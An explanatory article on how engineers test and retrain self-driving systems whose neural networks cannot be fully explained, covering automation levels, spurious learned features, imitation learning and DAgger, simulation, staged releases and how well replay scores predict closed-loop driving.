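# Testing a Self-Driving System Whose Neural Network Cannot Be Fully Explained

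## What is a black-box driving network, and why can its decisions not be fully explained?

A self-driving system consists of the sensors, computers and software that steer, accelerate and brake a road vehicle for some or all of a trip. In most current designs, a neural network turns readings from cameras, radar and laser scanners into driving decisions. A neural network is a very large mathematical function. Training on examples determines its numerical settings, called weights; programmers do not choose them individually. The driving network is the trained network, or set of networks, that makes the driving decisions. Engineers call it a black box because its developers can record what it does on any road but cannot fully explain why it does it.

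When engineers find a failure in such a network, they change the training data or the training method, retrain the network, test it again and release the result, because they cannot fix it by rewriting a faulty line of code. This cycle is the improvement loop. How safe it must make the system depends partly on whether a person sits in the car ready to catch mistakes.

### Driver assistance and driverless operation

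SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) defines the industry's terms and sorts automation into six levels, from 0 to 5. Levels up to 2 are driver assistance, in which the system may steer and control the speed at the same time but the human remains the driver. *Levels of Automation*, a summary from the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, describes the human's job as "You drive, you monitor." The person must supervise, by which SAE International means watching how the feature performs, responding when it acts wrongly and doing whatever part of the driving it leaves undone.

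At Level 3 the system drives, and a person must stand by to take over on request. At Level 4 it drives within a limited service area and needs no human driver, so a taxi with nobody at the wheel is a Level 4 vehicle. Level 5 would remove the limits on where and when the system can drive.

At Level 2, a human driver is supposed to catch the system's mistakes. But people who supervise automation that performs well soon come to trust it too much and react more slowly when it fails, according to *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety*. A driverless car lacks even this limited protection.

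A Level 4 system's operational design domain is the set of conditions it is designed to drive in, including roads, weather, speeds and times of day. SAE International gives one example of a vehicle that operates only inside a military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 miles per hour. A narrow domain makes a safety claim easier to support because the company only has to show that the car drives safely there. But even a domain limited to city streets in daylight includes many kinds of pedestrians in varied clothing, and the car may encounter rain or worn lane markings partway through a trip.

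### Training from examples

The chipmaker Nvidia built a network in 2016 that is small enough to describe almost completely. *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues, 2016) explains how the team taught it to steer. People drove cars with three cameras behind the windscreen, mostly around central New Jersey, while a computer logged the steering. By late March 2016 the team had about 72 hours of driving. Each training example paired a single video frame with the driver's steering command at that moment.

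Training then repeated one operation a great many times. The network took a frame and computed a steering command, and the software compared that command with the human's. If s(x, w) is the network's command for frame x with weights w, and h is the human's command for the same frame, the quantity to reduce is the average over all frames of

(s(x, w) − h)²

A procedure named backpropagation works out, for every weight, whether raising or lowering it would shrink this error, and the software nudges each weight accordingly. (The team expressed steering as one divided by the turning radius, so that driving straight ahead counts as zero instead of infinity.)

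A network trained only on recordings of good drivers would slowly drift off the road, because good drivers rarely leave their lane and the recordings contain few examples of how to recover. The team therefore added artificially shifted and rotated images, and paired each with a steering command that would bring the car back into position within two seconds.

The finished network had about 250,000 adjustable numbers. On a typical local drive, it steered about 98% of the time, excluding lane changes and turns from one road to another, and it drove ten miles of a divided highway without human intervention. The engineers had not explicitly trained it to recognize roads, and the human's steering was the only training signal. Yet when they displayed the activity in its first two layers, the outline of an unpaved road was clearly visible.

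### Modular and end-to-end designs

The older way to build a self-driving system divides the work among modules. For example, the perception module might detect a cyclist ahead on the right. The prediction module then estimates where the cyclist will be in a few seconds, the planning module picks a path that leaves enough room, and the control module turns that path into steering and braking. Engineers can read the messages that pass between the modules, so if the car passes too close, they can check whether perception missed the cyclist or planning left too little room.

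Modular systems lose information between modules. In their survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) write that each module has a clear objective and fails in fairly interpretable ways, but they describe the interfaces as brittle. A planner can work only with what perception passes on, and perception may discard a detail the planner needed.

An end-to-end system is trained as a whole, from sensor input to planned path or steering, so training adjusts every earlier stage in response to an error in the final decision. As a result, Bojarski and colleagues noted that they could not cleanly separate the layers of Nvidia's 2016 network that pick out road features from the layers that steer.

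Modular and end-to-end designs can overlap. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* quotes Waymo's Dragomir Anguelov, who points out that "end-to-end" describes a training strategy, not an architecture, so a system can have modules and still be trained as a whole. Splitting a system into modules also doesn't make it transparent, because the perception module is usually a neural network too.

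Some developers have given up messages that engineers can read because parts of driving are hard to write down as rules. Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's head of AI, told a conference that the company had used a modular approach because it was "so much easier to debug", but gave it up after finding human values in driving very hard to codify. Nvidia's engineers had a similar reason. In *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments*, Bojarski, Chen and colleagues (2020) show a snow-covered New Jersey road on which a later version of the network drove reasonably well, and ask how anyone would write rules for driving there.

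Current systems are much larger and usually mix the two designs. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes large learned components that are trained end to end but also produce readable lists of objects and road features. A separate onboard layer checks each planned path. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) criticises purer end-to-end designs, such as those Tesla and Wayve favour, as prone to "black box failures". Nvidia presented its Alpamayo 2 Super model at a Japanese industry summit covered in 日経ビジネス電子版 Special's *E2E自動運転サミット2026 イベントリポート* (2026). The model has 34 billion parameters, and the version for the car has about 2 billion, some 8,000 times as many as the 2016 network.

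### Three meanings of "black box"

People use the phrase for three different conditions, and each calls for a different remedy.

A driving network is sometimes called a black box because outsiders have no access to it. If the company keeps the network's weights private, a regulator or crash investigator may see only what the car did. Laws or contracts can give them access. Philip Koopman, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, notes in IEEE Spectrum's *Why AI Makes It Hard to Prove That Self-Driving Cars Are Safe* that aviation already has independent representatives who work inside manufacturers under non-disclosure agreements.

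The harder problem is that even people with access to every weight do not fully understand the network. Writing about their own field in 2020, Bojarski and colleagues said it is "usually impossible to fully understand" how a large network produces its output. Given the same frame, a steering network like Nvidia's computes the same command every time, and an engineer could print out each multiplication along the way. But the engineer has no description, much shorter than the network itself, that a person could follow and use to predict what the car will do in a new place. Bojarski and colleagues think this is unavoidable because driving itself is complex, and they hold that high performance always requires giving up fine-grained explainability. They present this as a conviction from experience, without proof.

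Engineers can partly understand a driving network. For example, they can see road outlines in the early layers of the 2016 network, and they can read Waymo's list of detected objects. If a car passes very close to a cyclist, an engineer can confirm that the cyclist was on the list, but the list does not explain why the car passed so close. Researchers use explanation methods to try to understand more of the network.

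A driving network is a black box because we can observe its behaviour, but nobody, including its developers, can fully explain the reasons for it. This lack of understanding is the aspect that matters most for testing.

### A detector that may have learned orange

IEEE Spectrum reports Koopman's hypothetical example of this difficulty. A company wants its car to learn to avoid pedestrians, so it has people in orange safety shirts stand around while the car trains. The network may be learning to recognise hands, arms and legs, or it may just as well be learning to recognise an orange shirt.

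Every pedestrian in those recordings wears orange. Suppose nothing else in them is orange. Then the rules "avoid people" and "avoid orange" give the same answer on every training frame. Both have zero error, so the training procedure has no basis for selecting one over the other, and an excellent score on similar recordings would not show which rule the network had learned.

Reading the code does not reveal which rule the network learned, because the code would be the same whichever rule that was. It specifies how many layers the network has and how the software adjusts the weights. The weights would differ, but they are long lists of numbers with no entry labeled "shirt". Koopman says that looking inside the model yields only statistical numbers.

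A tester can tell the two rules apart by putting a person in a grey coat in front of the car or hanging an orange shirt on a fence, but only after somebody suspects the colour. Koopman gives a subtler example, in which all the training took place in summer and nobody wore a hat. There is no end to the features a network might have learned to rely on, and a tester can try only the ones that come to mind.

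Real networks have made mistakes of this kind. The same article describes an image-recognition network at Google that could identify dumbbells only when an arm was attached. Nvidia's own car had a similar problem before a public demonstration in Las Vegas in January 2017. The team had trained the network on recordings of the demonstration course made during an unusual rainy spell. The car drove worse when the sun came out, and it failed to stay in its lanes when the organisers changed the fences and banners around the track. Bojarski and colleagues retrained it on the spot with more varied light and different objects at the trackside, and it drove well for the rest of the event. The network had evidently come to depend on the banners, which a person learning the course would have ignored. The engineers were able to fix the fault without finding out how the network had used them.

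### Where ordinary software assurance breaks down

Safety engineers have an established method for software written by hand. They state a requirement, for example that the doors must not unlock while the car is moving. A programmer writes lines of code to meet it, a reviewer traces the requirement to those lines and reads them, and a tester checks that they work. Anyone who doubts the result can repeat the review and the tests.

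With a driving network, the trail fails at its first step, the written requirements. Koopman told IEEE Spectrum that machine learning is a problem because engineers do not know how to write the requirements down. They can write "recognise pedestrians", but they turned to machine learning because they cannot define a pedestrian in terms of pixels. The training examples replace the missing specification, and the network may learn incidental details from them, such as the orange shirts, as well as what people look like.

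The reviewer then has no code for handling pedestrians to review, and there may be no identifiable group of weights that handles them either. Testing is also less informative. A tester who can read an explicit rule can argue that one case represents every other case the rule treats the same way. Without a readable rule, the tester can't make that argument, and a pass with one pedestrian in the rain guarantees little about the next. Matthieu Roy, a dependability engineer at France's National Center for Scientific Research who had worked on both cars and aircraft, said in the same article that nobody would put such an algorithm into a plane, "because then you cannot prove the system is correct". Ordinary assurance still works for the conventional code around the network, such as a controller that turns a planned path into wheel angles.

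*Advancing Autonomous Driving System Testing* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) surveys how testers approach these systems. It distinguishes black-box testing, which uses only a system's inputs and outputs, from white-box testing, which has full access to the internals, and gray-box testing, which has partial access. Among respondents who worked on end-to-end systems, 65% used black-box testing, 50% used gray-box testing, and none used white-box testing.

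These figures come from only 20 people who worked on end-to-end systems, 15 of them from research institutes. They were among 100 survey respondents whom the researchers found through personal contacts and e-mail addresses on the code-sharing site GitHub. The percentages represent about 13 and 10 people, some of whom gave both answers. Even in a random sample, zero out of 20 would be compatible with a true share of up to about 14%, since (1 − 0.14)²⁰ is roughly 0.05.

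About 90% of respondents who tested whole modular systems also used black-box testing, so the zero figure for white-box testing is more informative. Among respondents who tested modular systems that exchange data with other vehicles or roadside equipment, about 66% did use white-box testing, to analyse how the modules interact and whether their logic complies with the rules.

Liao and colleagues attribute the zero to internal workings that are "not directly accessible", but this confuses access with understanding, since a team that trains its own network can inspect every weight in it. They also note, more accurately, that how to apply white-box or even gray-box testing directly to a neural network remains an open problem. They suggest that the gray-box answers may refer to tools that estimate how strongly each input feature affects the output, or to checkpoints that engineers insert between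 layers to see whether the intermediate signals look as expected. Both reveal less than gray-box testing of conventional software does. In the survey, researchers and algorithm developers tended to regard end-to-end systems as the simpler kind because fewer interfaces can fail, while practitioners who had to deploy them thought they might be more complex because an opaque network is harder to debug, validate and check against the rules.

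## How do engineers repair a fault in a network they cannot read?

Nvidia's engineers repaired their car in Las Vegas without finding out how its network had used the trackside banners. Most repairs to driving networks are similar. Engineers guess which part of the scene causes the bad behaviour, retrain the network based on that guess, and test whether it drives better. Alex Kendall, chief executive of the British self-driving company Wayve, thinks it naive to ask for much more. In Sequoia Capital's *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0*, a 2025 podcast interview, he doubts that anyone could build a complex intelligent machine and still trace its behaviour to "a single line of code".

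Suppose a company runs driverless taxis that hesitate at unprotected left turns, which cross oncoming traffic without a green arrow. A taxi often sits at the line through gaps that almost any human driver would take. (The company and all its figures are invented.) Its engineers would work through the improvement loop roughly like this:

1. Detect a failure, through a collision, hard braking, a human takeover, a complaint, or software that reviews the driving.
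2. Search the fleet's logs for similar cases, and set some of them aside for testing.
3. Guess the cause.
4. Alter recorded scenes so that the suspected cause is present in some and absent in others, and run the current network in all of them. If its behaviour does not change, go back to step 3.
5. Change the training examples, their labels, the reward or the training objective.
6. Retrain the network.
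7. Compare the old and new versions on the cases set aside and on situations that the old version handled well. If the fault persists or a regression appears, go back to step 3 or step 5.
8. Release the new version in stages, and withdraw it if it does worse.
9. Monitor the fleet, and return to step 1.

*Testing Between the Test Cases* (Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher, 2026) calls the prevailing practice a "test-and-patch cycle". The name is fair, although retraining can change any weight in the network, whereas a patch to ordinary software changes a few known lines.

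### Finding the failure and others like it

Hesitation is hard to detect because it causes no collision or hard braking. In a supervised car, the driver may lose patience and take over. Tesla's driver-assistance software has let drivers select a reason after a takeover since version 14.3.2, released in April 2026, according to TeslaMagz. This helps because engineers cannot tell from a takeover alone whether the system made a mistake or the driver just got nervous. A driverless taxi has nobody to take over, so the company depends on complaints and on software that reviews trips. Waymo has tuned its reviewing software to assess how smoothly a car gets through a turn, as well as whether it drives safely and legally.

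One complaint is too little to train on, so the taxi company's engineers search the logs for every left turn in which the taxi waited even though the next oncoming car was more than seven seconds away. Suppose they find 1,000 and set 300 aside.

Engineers can search the logs only for things the system records, such as the distance to other vehicles. For failures that are hard to describe in advance, Kendall says, Wayve uses unsupervised learning, which groups recordings by similarity without human labels. This picks out unusual events and situations in which the system performs poorly, and Wayve then concentrates training on them. Selection matters because the logs are so large. Teslarati reports that Tesla's Elluswamy puts the company's fleet data at the equivalent of 500 years of driving every day, and that software picks out the most valuable samples.

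Engineers have to guess which cases count as similar before they can search for them. If they look only at junctions with traffic lights, they will not learn whether the taxi also hesitates at junctions without lights.

### Checking the guess on altered scenes

The engineers watch some of the recordings and notice that, in most of them, a van on the far side of the junction is also waiting to turn left. They can think of two explanations. The network may respond to the van as if it were about to drive straight on, into the taxi's path. Or the van may block the taxi's sensors from detecting oncoming traffic in the lane beside it.

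Engineers cannot settle this from the recordings, because the van is both a waiting vehicle and an obstruction. But the repair depends on the answer. If the network misjudges the van, the taxi should learn to go. If the van hides the lane, waiting is sensible, and the taxi should learn to edge forward until its sensors cover the lane. Training it just to go sooner would be dangerous in that case.

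So the engineers take 200 of the recorded scenes and produce four versions of each. They keep the van, swap it for a low sports car that hides nothing, put a builder's fence where the van stood, or leave the space empty. They run the unchanged network in every version and count how often the taxi hesitates:

| Opposite the taxi | View of the oncoming lane | Taxi hesitates |
|---|---|---|
| Van waiting to turn left | Blocked | 62% |
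| Sports car waiting to turn left | Open | 58% |
| Builder's fence | Blocked | 14% |
| Nothing | Open | 11% |

The waiting vehicle makes a large difference, while the blocked view makes hardly any. This supports the first explanation but does not show which feature of the waiting vehicle the network responds to. It may be the flashing indicator, but the engineers would have to think of that possibility and then edit the scenes again with the indicator off to find out.

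*The Waymo World Model* (Waymo, 2026) describes a tool for such edits. A world model is a network that generates what the sensors would register next, given what the car does. Waymo's engineers can change the car's route, move other road users, alter their behaviour, or describe the weather in words. In one example Waymo gives, which is close to the taxi's problem, engineers rerun an event in which the car yielded and check whether it could safely have driven more confidently. Wayve has built similar models. One of them, described in *GAIA-2* (2025), generates video for several cameras at once and lets engineers control the car's motion, other road users, the surroundings and the road layout. These models help only as far as the scenes they generate resemble real ones.

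### Why imitation alone drifts

Engineers could add recordings of good human drivers who turn left in front of waiting vehicles. This may help the taxi to start, but the recordings would not show what to do if it pulled out, hesitated again and stopped halfway across the junction. Nvidia had to fill the same gap with shifted camera images.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, set out how bad the problem can get. Suppose a network makes T decisions during a drive, and each decision carries a cost between 0 and 1. Let ε be the chance that the network departs from the expert's choice, averaged over the situations that the expert gets into. If J is the expected total cost of a drive, then

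J(network) ≤ J(expert) + T²ε

The square comes from multiplying two factors of T. Over T decisions, the expected number of mistakes in familiar situations is at most Tε. After a mistake, the car may be somewhere the expert never went, where ε no longer describes its error rate, and in the worst case every remaining decision receives the maximum penalty of 1. At most T decisions remain, so the bound is T × Tε = T²ε.

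If a network makes ten decisions a second and departs from the expert once in 10,000 decisions, then over one minute T is 600 and the bound on the extra cost is 36. Over two minutes the bound is 144, four times as much. Many networks will stay far below this bound. But Ross and colleagues point out that for some tasks the cost does grow with the square of T, so no better general guarantee exists for plain imitation.

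### Dataset aggregation

Engineers can repair the fault with dataset aggregation, or DAgger. An expert drives first, and the engineers train a network on the recordings. Then the network drives, possibly with the expert in control part of the time, and the expert gives the right action for each situation the network encounters. The engineers add these answers to all the earlier data, retrain, and repeat. At the end, they keep the version that does best in validation.

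The guarantee becomes

J(network) ≤ J(expert) + uTε′ + a constant

ε′ is the error of the best single network in hindsight, measured over all the situations that the successive versions encountered. The factor u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert drives from then on. The middle term grows in proportion to driving time. If u is 5 and the error rate is the same as before, it is 0.3 for one minute and 0.6 for two.

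DAgger's guarantee requires an expert who can label the situations the network gets into. Some network of the chosen kind must be able to fit all the pooled data, or ε′ will be large. The number of rounds has to grow roughly with u times T. The proof also assumes that the training error is strongly convex, meaning it is shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point. The error of a simple linear controller can meet this condition, but a deep network's error, as a function of its weights, generally does not. The theorem therefore does not strictly apply to a modern driving network, though DAgger is a sound idea with good experimental support.

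The condition on u matters most for safety. If the expert can always get back to normal driving within a few steps, u is small. But if one wrong action can ruin the rest of the drive, u can be as large as T, and the total error can again grow with the square of T. An expert can recover when a taxi drifts half a metre in an empty lane, but may not be able to once it has pulled out in front of a truck. More expert labelling cannot make an unrecoverable state recoverable.

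Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game in which a kart can fall off a track floating in space. Under plain imitation, adding more laps by the human expert did not make the kart fall less often, because the laps were nearly all alike. With DAgger, using about 1,000 training examples a round, the kart almost never fell after five rounds and never fell after fifteen. A second game, *Super Mario Bros.*, is closer to the taxi's situation. The character trained by plain imitation often got stuck against an obstacle, because the expert always jumped from further back and had never shown how to get free.

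Ghalan and colleagues used the same method on camera-based steering in a driving simulator. Whenever the network steered the car out of its lane, a conventional path-following program supplied the correct recovery, and they retrained the network until the car stayed within 2.19 feet of the lane's centre. A program could act as the expert because the simulator provides the car's exact position. On a real road, the expert is usually a person. When a supervising driver takes over from a stalled car and completes the turn, the recording shows the right action in a situation that the network caused, much as DAgger requires. But such recordings cover only the moments people chose to correct, and after a few seconds they show situations that the human's driving created.

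### Practice in simulation

Engineers can also use reinforcement learning, in which the network drives in simulation, software scores the results with rewards and penalties, and training makes high-scoring actions more likely. The network practises in whatever situations its own actions lead to, including the middle of the junction, and no expert has to label them. The method requires a simulator in which other traffic responds sensibly, and rewards that match what the engineers want.

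Suppose the taxi company sets a training penalty of 1 point for each second of waiting and 10,000 points for a collision. If going now would save eight seconds, training favours going whenever the chance of a collision is below 8 in 10,000. The engineers could fix the hesitation by doubling the penalty for waiting, but that would also raise the acceptable chance of a collision to 16 in 10,000 at every junction, including those where the taxi was right to wait. Given what the altered scenes showed, they would do better to keep the penalty unchanged and give the network more practice at junctions where a vehicle is waiting opposite.

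*Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) reports that further training by reinforcement learning inside a world model substantially reduced an end-to-end system's collision rate and increased the share of scenarios it completed. The test scenes were separate from the training scenes, but the researchers built both with the same world model. The tests would therefore have missed driving habits that work only in that model's version of traffic.

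### Comparing the old version with the new

The retrained taxi hesitates in only 60 of the 300 turns that the engineers set aside. The old version hesitated in all 300, but the engineers chose them for that reason, so almost any retrained network would look better on them. For a fairer comparison, the engineers can make a control version by retraining the old network on the same number of ordinary left turns, with no waiting vehicles in them. If the control version hesitates in 200 of the 300 turns, the examples with waiting vehicles probably explain the difference. If it also hesitates in about 60, the test doesn't support the engineers' guess about the cause, even though the taxi now hesitates less often.

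Engineers also need to know what the new version does worse. Suppose they rerun 5,000 left turns that the old version handled well, and the new version pulls out too early in four. Those four regressions could matter more than the 240 hesitations it fixed, because pulling out too early can injure people. *Industry Best Practices in Robotics Software Engineering* (2022) reports that Waymo used simulation for this kind of regression testing and added newly discovered scenarios to its test-track programme.

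Shadow mode lets engineers compare the versions on real roads. The new version receives live sensor data and computes what it would do, while a human or the old version drives the car. *Towards Knowledge-driven Autonomous Driving* (2023) describes this as a form of virtual testing that uses the human driver's decisions as the standard. A company can collect many comparisons this way without putting anyone at risk, and can learn how often and where the versions disagree.

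Suppose the old version waits at the line for eleven seconds, and the new version would have gone after four. The engineers can use the log to calculate whether the gap before the next oncoming car was long enough. They cannot learn whether the oncoming driver would have slowed down or sped up, because the taxi never moved. They also cannot learn whether the new version would have finished the turn or stopped halfway, because a tenth of a second after it chose to go, it received another view from the stop line and never had to deal with the middle of the junction.

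This makes shadow mode an open-loop test, so it misses drift. *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2025) points out that open-loop tests in general evaluate a system only in situations close to the expert's path and never test whether it can recover after leaving that path. The new version may also disagree with the driver because the driver was wrong, so a disagreement is not necessarily an error.

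### Releasing in stages

In a staged release, a company first installs the new version in a few cars, often with test drivers inside, and adds more cars only if the results remain good. The taxi company might begin with 500 left turns in one district, which is enough to show whether the cars hesitate less often. But a new fault that occurs in one turn in 10,000 has about a 95% chance of not appearing in those 500 turns, so the company has to keep monitoring after the whole fleet has the new version.

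Tesla's releases give some idea of the pace. Electrek (2025) reported that Elon Musk had promised version 14 for September 2025, but Tesla found a bug and delayed it until October. Version 14.3 followed in April 2026 and seems to have gone first to well-known Tesla enthusiasts, according to Tesla North's *Tesla FSD 14.3 Launches with 2026.2.9.6 Update* (2026). By August 1, Tesla was distributing version 14.3.7, whose release notes appear in Tessie's *Version 2026.21.5* (2026). These notes open with the same items as the April notes, so an owner would struggle to tell from those items what the later version had repaired.

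### How Waymo, Tesla and Wayve run the loop

Waymo has automated much of the cycle. Its December 2025 account describes three systems: a Driver, a Simulator that generates virtual worlds to train the Driver, and a Critic that evaluates its driving. All three come from one large model. The full-size versions are too big to run in a car or to simulate and evaluate hundreds of millions of miles, so engineers train smaller networks to reproduce their behaviour.

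Waymo runs two loops with these systems. In the inner loop, the Driver practises in the Simulator by reinforcement learning. In the outer loop, the Critic flags poor driving in recordings of the fleet on the road. Waymo generates a better alternative for each event, adds it to the training data and retrains the Driver. It then tests the retrained Driver in the Simulator and has the Critic check the fix. The company releases the new Driver only after a separate safety review. The outer loop resembles DAgger because the situations come from the system's own driving and the corrections come from a better source. Waymo once relied heavily on recordings of human drivers, but its cars have now driven far more miles without a driver than those recordings cover.

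Waymo does not mention a step for finding out why the Driver went wrong. The loop can run without one, but people still have to decide what the Critic should flag and what counts as a better alternative. If they decide that the taxi should have gone four seconds earlier, they have assumed that the lane was clear and that the taxi's sensors could have confirmed it. Waymo says that a Driver without a good Critic risks "grading its own homework". Some of that risk remains when both derive from the same model, because a waiting van that the Driver misjudges may mislead the Critic too. Waymo also uses rider complaints and reviews by human experts, which are valuable partly because they do not come from that model.

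Tesla combines imitation with reinforcement learning. Tesla's *Article 39*, a document supporting its application for European approval, describes a network that learns to imitate safe, high-quality human driving. Trained operators drove nearly two million miles in Europe to collect examples, and Tesla kept that data separate from the miles it used for validation.

The release notes for version 14.3, which Tesla North reprinted, show which parts of the training Tesla's engineers changed. To improve the response to small animals, they focused reinforcement learning on harder examples and added rewards. For complex traffic lights, they trained on difficult cases from the fleet. For objects that hang or lean into the road, they searched the fleet's recordings for rare events. Tesla gave no figures for these repairs and did not explain what caused the faults. According to the commentator Sawyer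 Merritt's notes on a Tesla talk, the company also replays past failures to check new versions, and can insert a pedestrian or a car that cuts in.

Tesla also had safety drivers repeat fixed routes in six European cities. It had not trained the network on these routes. Between June and November 2025 the drivers ran more than 230,000 tests. The car passed 98.9% of the tests at roundabouts and 92.9% of those at stop signs, and Tesla recorded no safety-critical events. Repeating routes is a good way to compare versions, because the junctions stay the same even though the traffic changes. But the scoring would probably miss the taxi's fault. A test counts as failed only if the safety driver has to take over to keep the car safe or legal, and waiting too long at a junction is usually safe and legal.

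Wayve has about 50 developers working on one main production model and trains new large models month by month. Each new model needs what Kendall calls a safety licence before it goes on the road. Wayve relies on generated worlds partly because road testing is becoming less informative. In *Building Worlds to Evaluate Wheels*, Kembhavi (2025) explains that as visible errors become rarer, engineers need many more miles to measure a change, and most of those miles are uneventful. Wayve's newer world model, GAIA-3, can generate dangerous what-if situations for offline tests, according to Autonomous Vehicle International. Kendall says measurement, including the quick detection of regressions, still needs research.

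In the same interview with Sequoia Capital, Kendall describes Wayve's car making unprotected turns with a blocked view. The car nudged forward until its cameras covered the road, then completed the turn. Kendall credits this to training with world models and calls it emergent behaviour, meaning nobody specifically programmed it. He may be right, but the network also trained on recordings of human drivers, who nudge forward at such turns too, so it may have learned this from them. To separate the two explanations, Wayve would have to train a version without the world model and test it at the same junctions.

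## Do replay and simulation predict how the car will drive on the road?

The improvement loop depends on tests that show whether a retrained network drives better than the old one. Engineers run most of these tests on computers, where they are cheap and nobody gets hurt. Replaying recorded drives is a poor way to predict how the car will drive on the road unless engineers choose the scoring carefully. Simulation predicts better, and its average results for ordinary driving can closely match those from the road. There is much less evidence that it predicts rare crashes.

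### What is real in each kind of test

| Test | What the sensors receive | Other road users | The car's movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-loop replay | A real recording | As recorded | As the human drove |
| Closed-loop simulation | Computed images | Replayed or modelled | Modelled |
| Closed course | Real surroundings | Staged | Real |
| Supervised road test | Real surroundings | Real | Real, until the safety driver takes over |

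In open-loop replay, software feeds the network a recorded drive and compares the network's planned path with the path the human took. The images are real, but as in shadow mode, the network's plans don't affect which images it receives next, so the engineers have to assume that it would have kept the car close to the human's path.

In closed-loop simulation, a simulated car follows the network's plan, and the simulator computes the view from each new position. Engineers can see the car drift and recover, but they have to assume that the images, the car's physics and the other drivers are realistic enough.

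On a closed course, a real car drives among staged traffic, so engineers can repeat a dangerous manoeuvre safely. But the few cases they stage may not represent the many others they are assumed to cover. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2025) reports that most of the eight open driving systems in its experiments could pass a hard version of a test and fail an easier one, which testers usually don't expect. The paper also warns against tests that are too easy. If a car reaches a green light at a speed that lets it drive straight through, it passes whether or not it noticed the light.

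A supervised road test takes place in real traffic, but engineers cannot control or repeat what happens. When the safety driver takes over, the engineers can only estimate what the car would have done next.

Engineers can also combine these methods, such as by driving a real car on an empty track while its computer receives virtual traffic. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, therefore classify each part of a test separately as real or simulated. They describe two ways a simulator can mislead engineers. It may be less demanding than real driving, which hides failures and creates false confidence. It may also have faults of its own, which cause false alarms, so engineers waste time repairing problems that the real car does not have.

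### How a small error can hide a crash

The traditional open-loop score is the average distance between the network's planned path and the human's path. Suppose a human drives past a parked van at 10 metres per second and leaves a gap of half a metre. The software compares the planned and human positions at six moments, half a second apart.

Network A plans almost the same path, but at the third, fourth and fifth moments it is 0.3, 0.6 and 0.3 metres closer to the van. Its average error is

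(0 + 0 + 0.3 + 0.6 + 0.3 + 0) / 6 = 0.2 metres

At the fourth moment, the side of the car is 10 centimetres inside the van.

Network B keeps to the human's line but brakes gently, at 2 metres per second squared, to let an oncoming car through first. After t seconds it is t² metres behind the human, so its six errors are 0.25, 1, 2.25, 4, 6.25 and 9 metres, an average of 3.8 metres. Network B's braking is not a mistake, but its average error is 19 times that of the network that crashed.

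### The early evidence

In *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (2018), Codevilla, López and colleagues trained 45 networks to steer in CARLA, a driving simulator with hand-built towns. They compared each network's steering error on recorded drives with the share of trips it completed when it drove itself. The absolute correlation was only 0.39, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. It rose to 0.77 when the recordings included side cameras, which show roughly what a car sees after it has started to veer off.

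Two of the networks had similar average errors, but one completed most of its trips while the other crashed on every trip, usually because it turned at the wrong time or in the wrong direction. Codevilla and colleagues calculated the correlations only for the half of the networks with the better open-loop scores. Leaving out the other half tends to make a correlation weaker, but a developer would also be choosing among good networks.

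In *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) built a planner that received no camera images, only the car's speed, acceleration and rotation, plus a command such as "turn left". On nuScenes, then a standard collection of recorded drives, its average error was 0.35 metres. Two well-known camera-based planners, UniAD and VAD, also received the car's motion but had larger errors of 0.46 and 0.37 metres.

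One reason is that 73.9% of nuScenes consists of driving straight ahead, where a planner can do well by continuing as before. The car's acceleration also reveals some of what the human is doing, since a car that is already slowing down will probably continue to slow down. The paths from the planner without cameras hit the kerb 2.9% of the time, against 1.6% for UniAD and 2.5% for VAD, but the traditional score ignored kerb hits. When the researchers gave VAD blank images, its planned paths hardly got worse.

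### How current benchmarks score a plan

NAVSIM, a newer benchmark that also uses recorded drives, scores the consequences of a plan instead of its distance from the human's path. It simulates the network's four-second plan on a simplified overhead map. Its original score is

N × D × (5T + 2C + 5P) / 12

N is 0 if the car causes a serious collision, and D is 0 if it leaves the drivable area. T measures whether the car keeps a safe time gap to a possible collision, C measures comfort and P measures progress. All of them range from 0 to 1. Network A hits the van, so N is 0 and the score is 0. If Network B gets 0.7 for progress and 1 for everything else, it scores (5 + 2 + 3.5) / 12, or about 0.88.

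Another benchmark, WOD-E2E, focuses on rare situations and, according to Guan and colleagues, includes human raters' preferences. A plan can therefore score well without copying the recorded driver.

*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examines whether such scores predict driving better than distance does. It collects published results for systems tested both on recordings and in Bench2Drive, a set of 220 short closed-loop routes in CARLA. If the traditional distance score predicted driving perfectly, its rank correlation with closed-loop results would be −1, because lower error would mean better driving. The paper reports −0.36, but the seven pairs of scores it lists give about −0.14. With only seven systems, neither figure is distinguishable from no relationship.

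The NAVSIM score did much better, with a rank correlation of 0.90 across eight systems, although with so few systems a true correlation of 0.6 could easily produce the same result. The collision part of the score alone reached only 0.45, partly because all eight systems scored between 97.8 and 99.5 on it. SafeDrive had the best collision score but came only fifth in closed-loop driving. Wang and colleagues attribute this to penalties for driving too slowly, but they also say the scoring rules used for this comparison count slow driving separately, so the cause remains unclear.

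Open-loop scores may be more useful when a company compares versions of one network. Wang and colleagues cite a finding by Waymo's researchers that, within one family of networks, open-loop error and closed-loop failures fall together predictably as data and computing power grow. The relationship does not hold between different designs. The taxi company could therefore use replay to reject obviously bad versions quickly, but it would still need closed-loop tests to choose among the rest.

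Vision-language models, which process both images and text, show a similar pattern. In *DriveHierarchy* (2026), the models' closed-loop driving had a rank correlation of 0.66 with their scores for identifying what is in a driving scene, but only 0.42 with their scores for higher-level reasoning about the scene.

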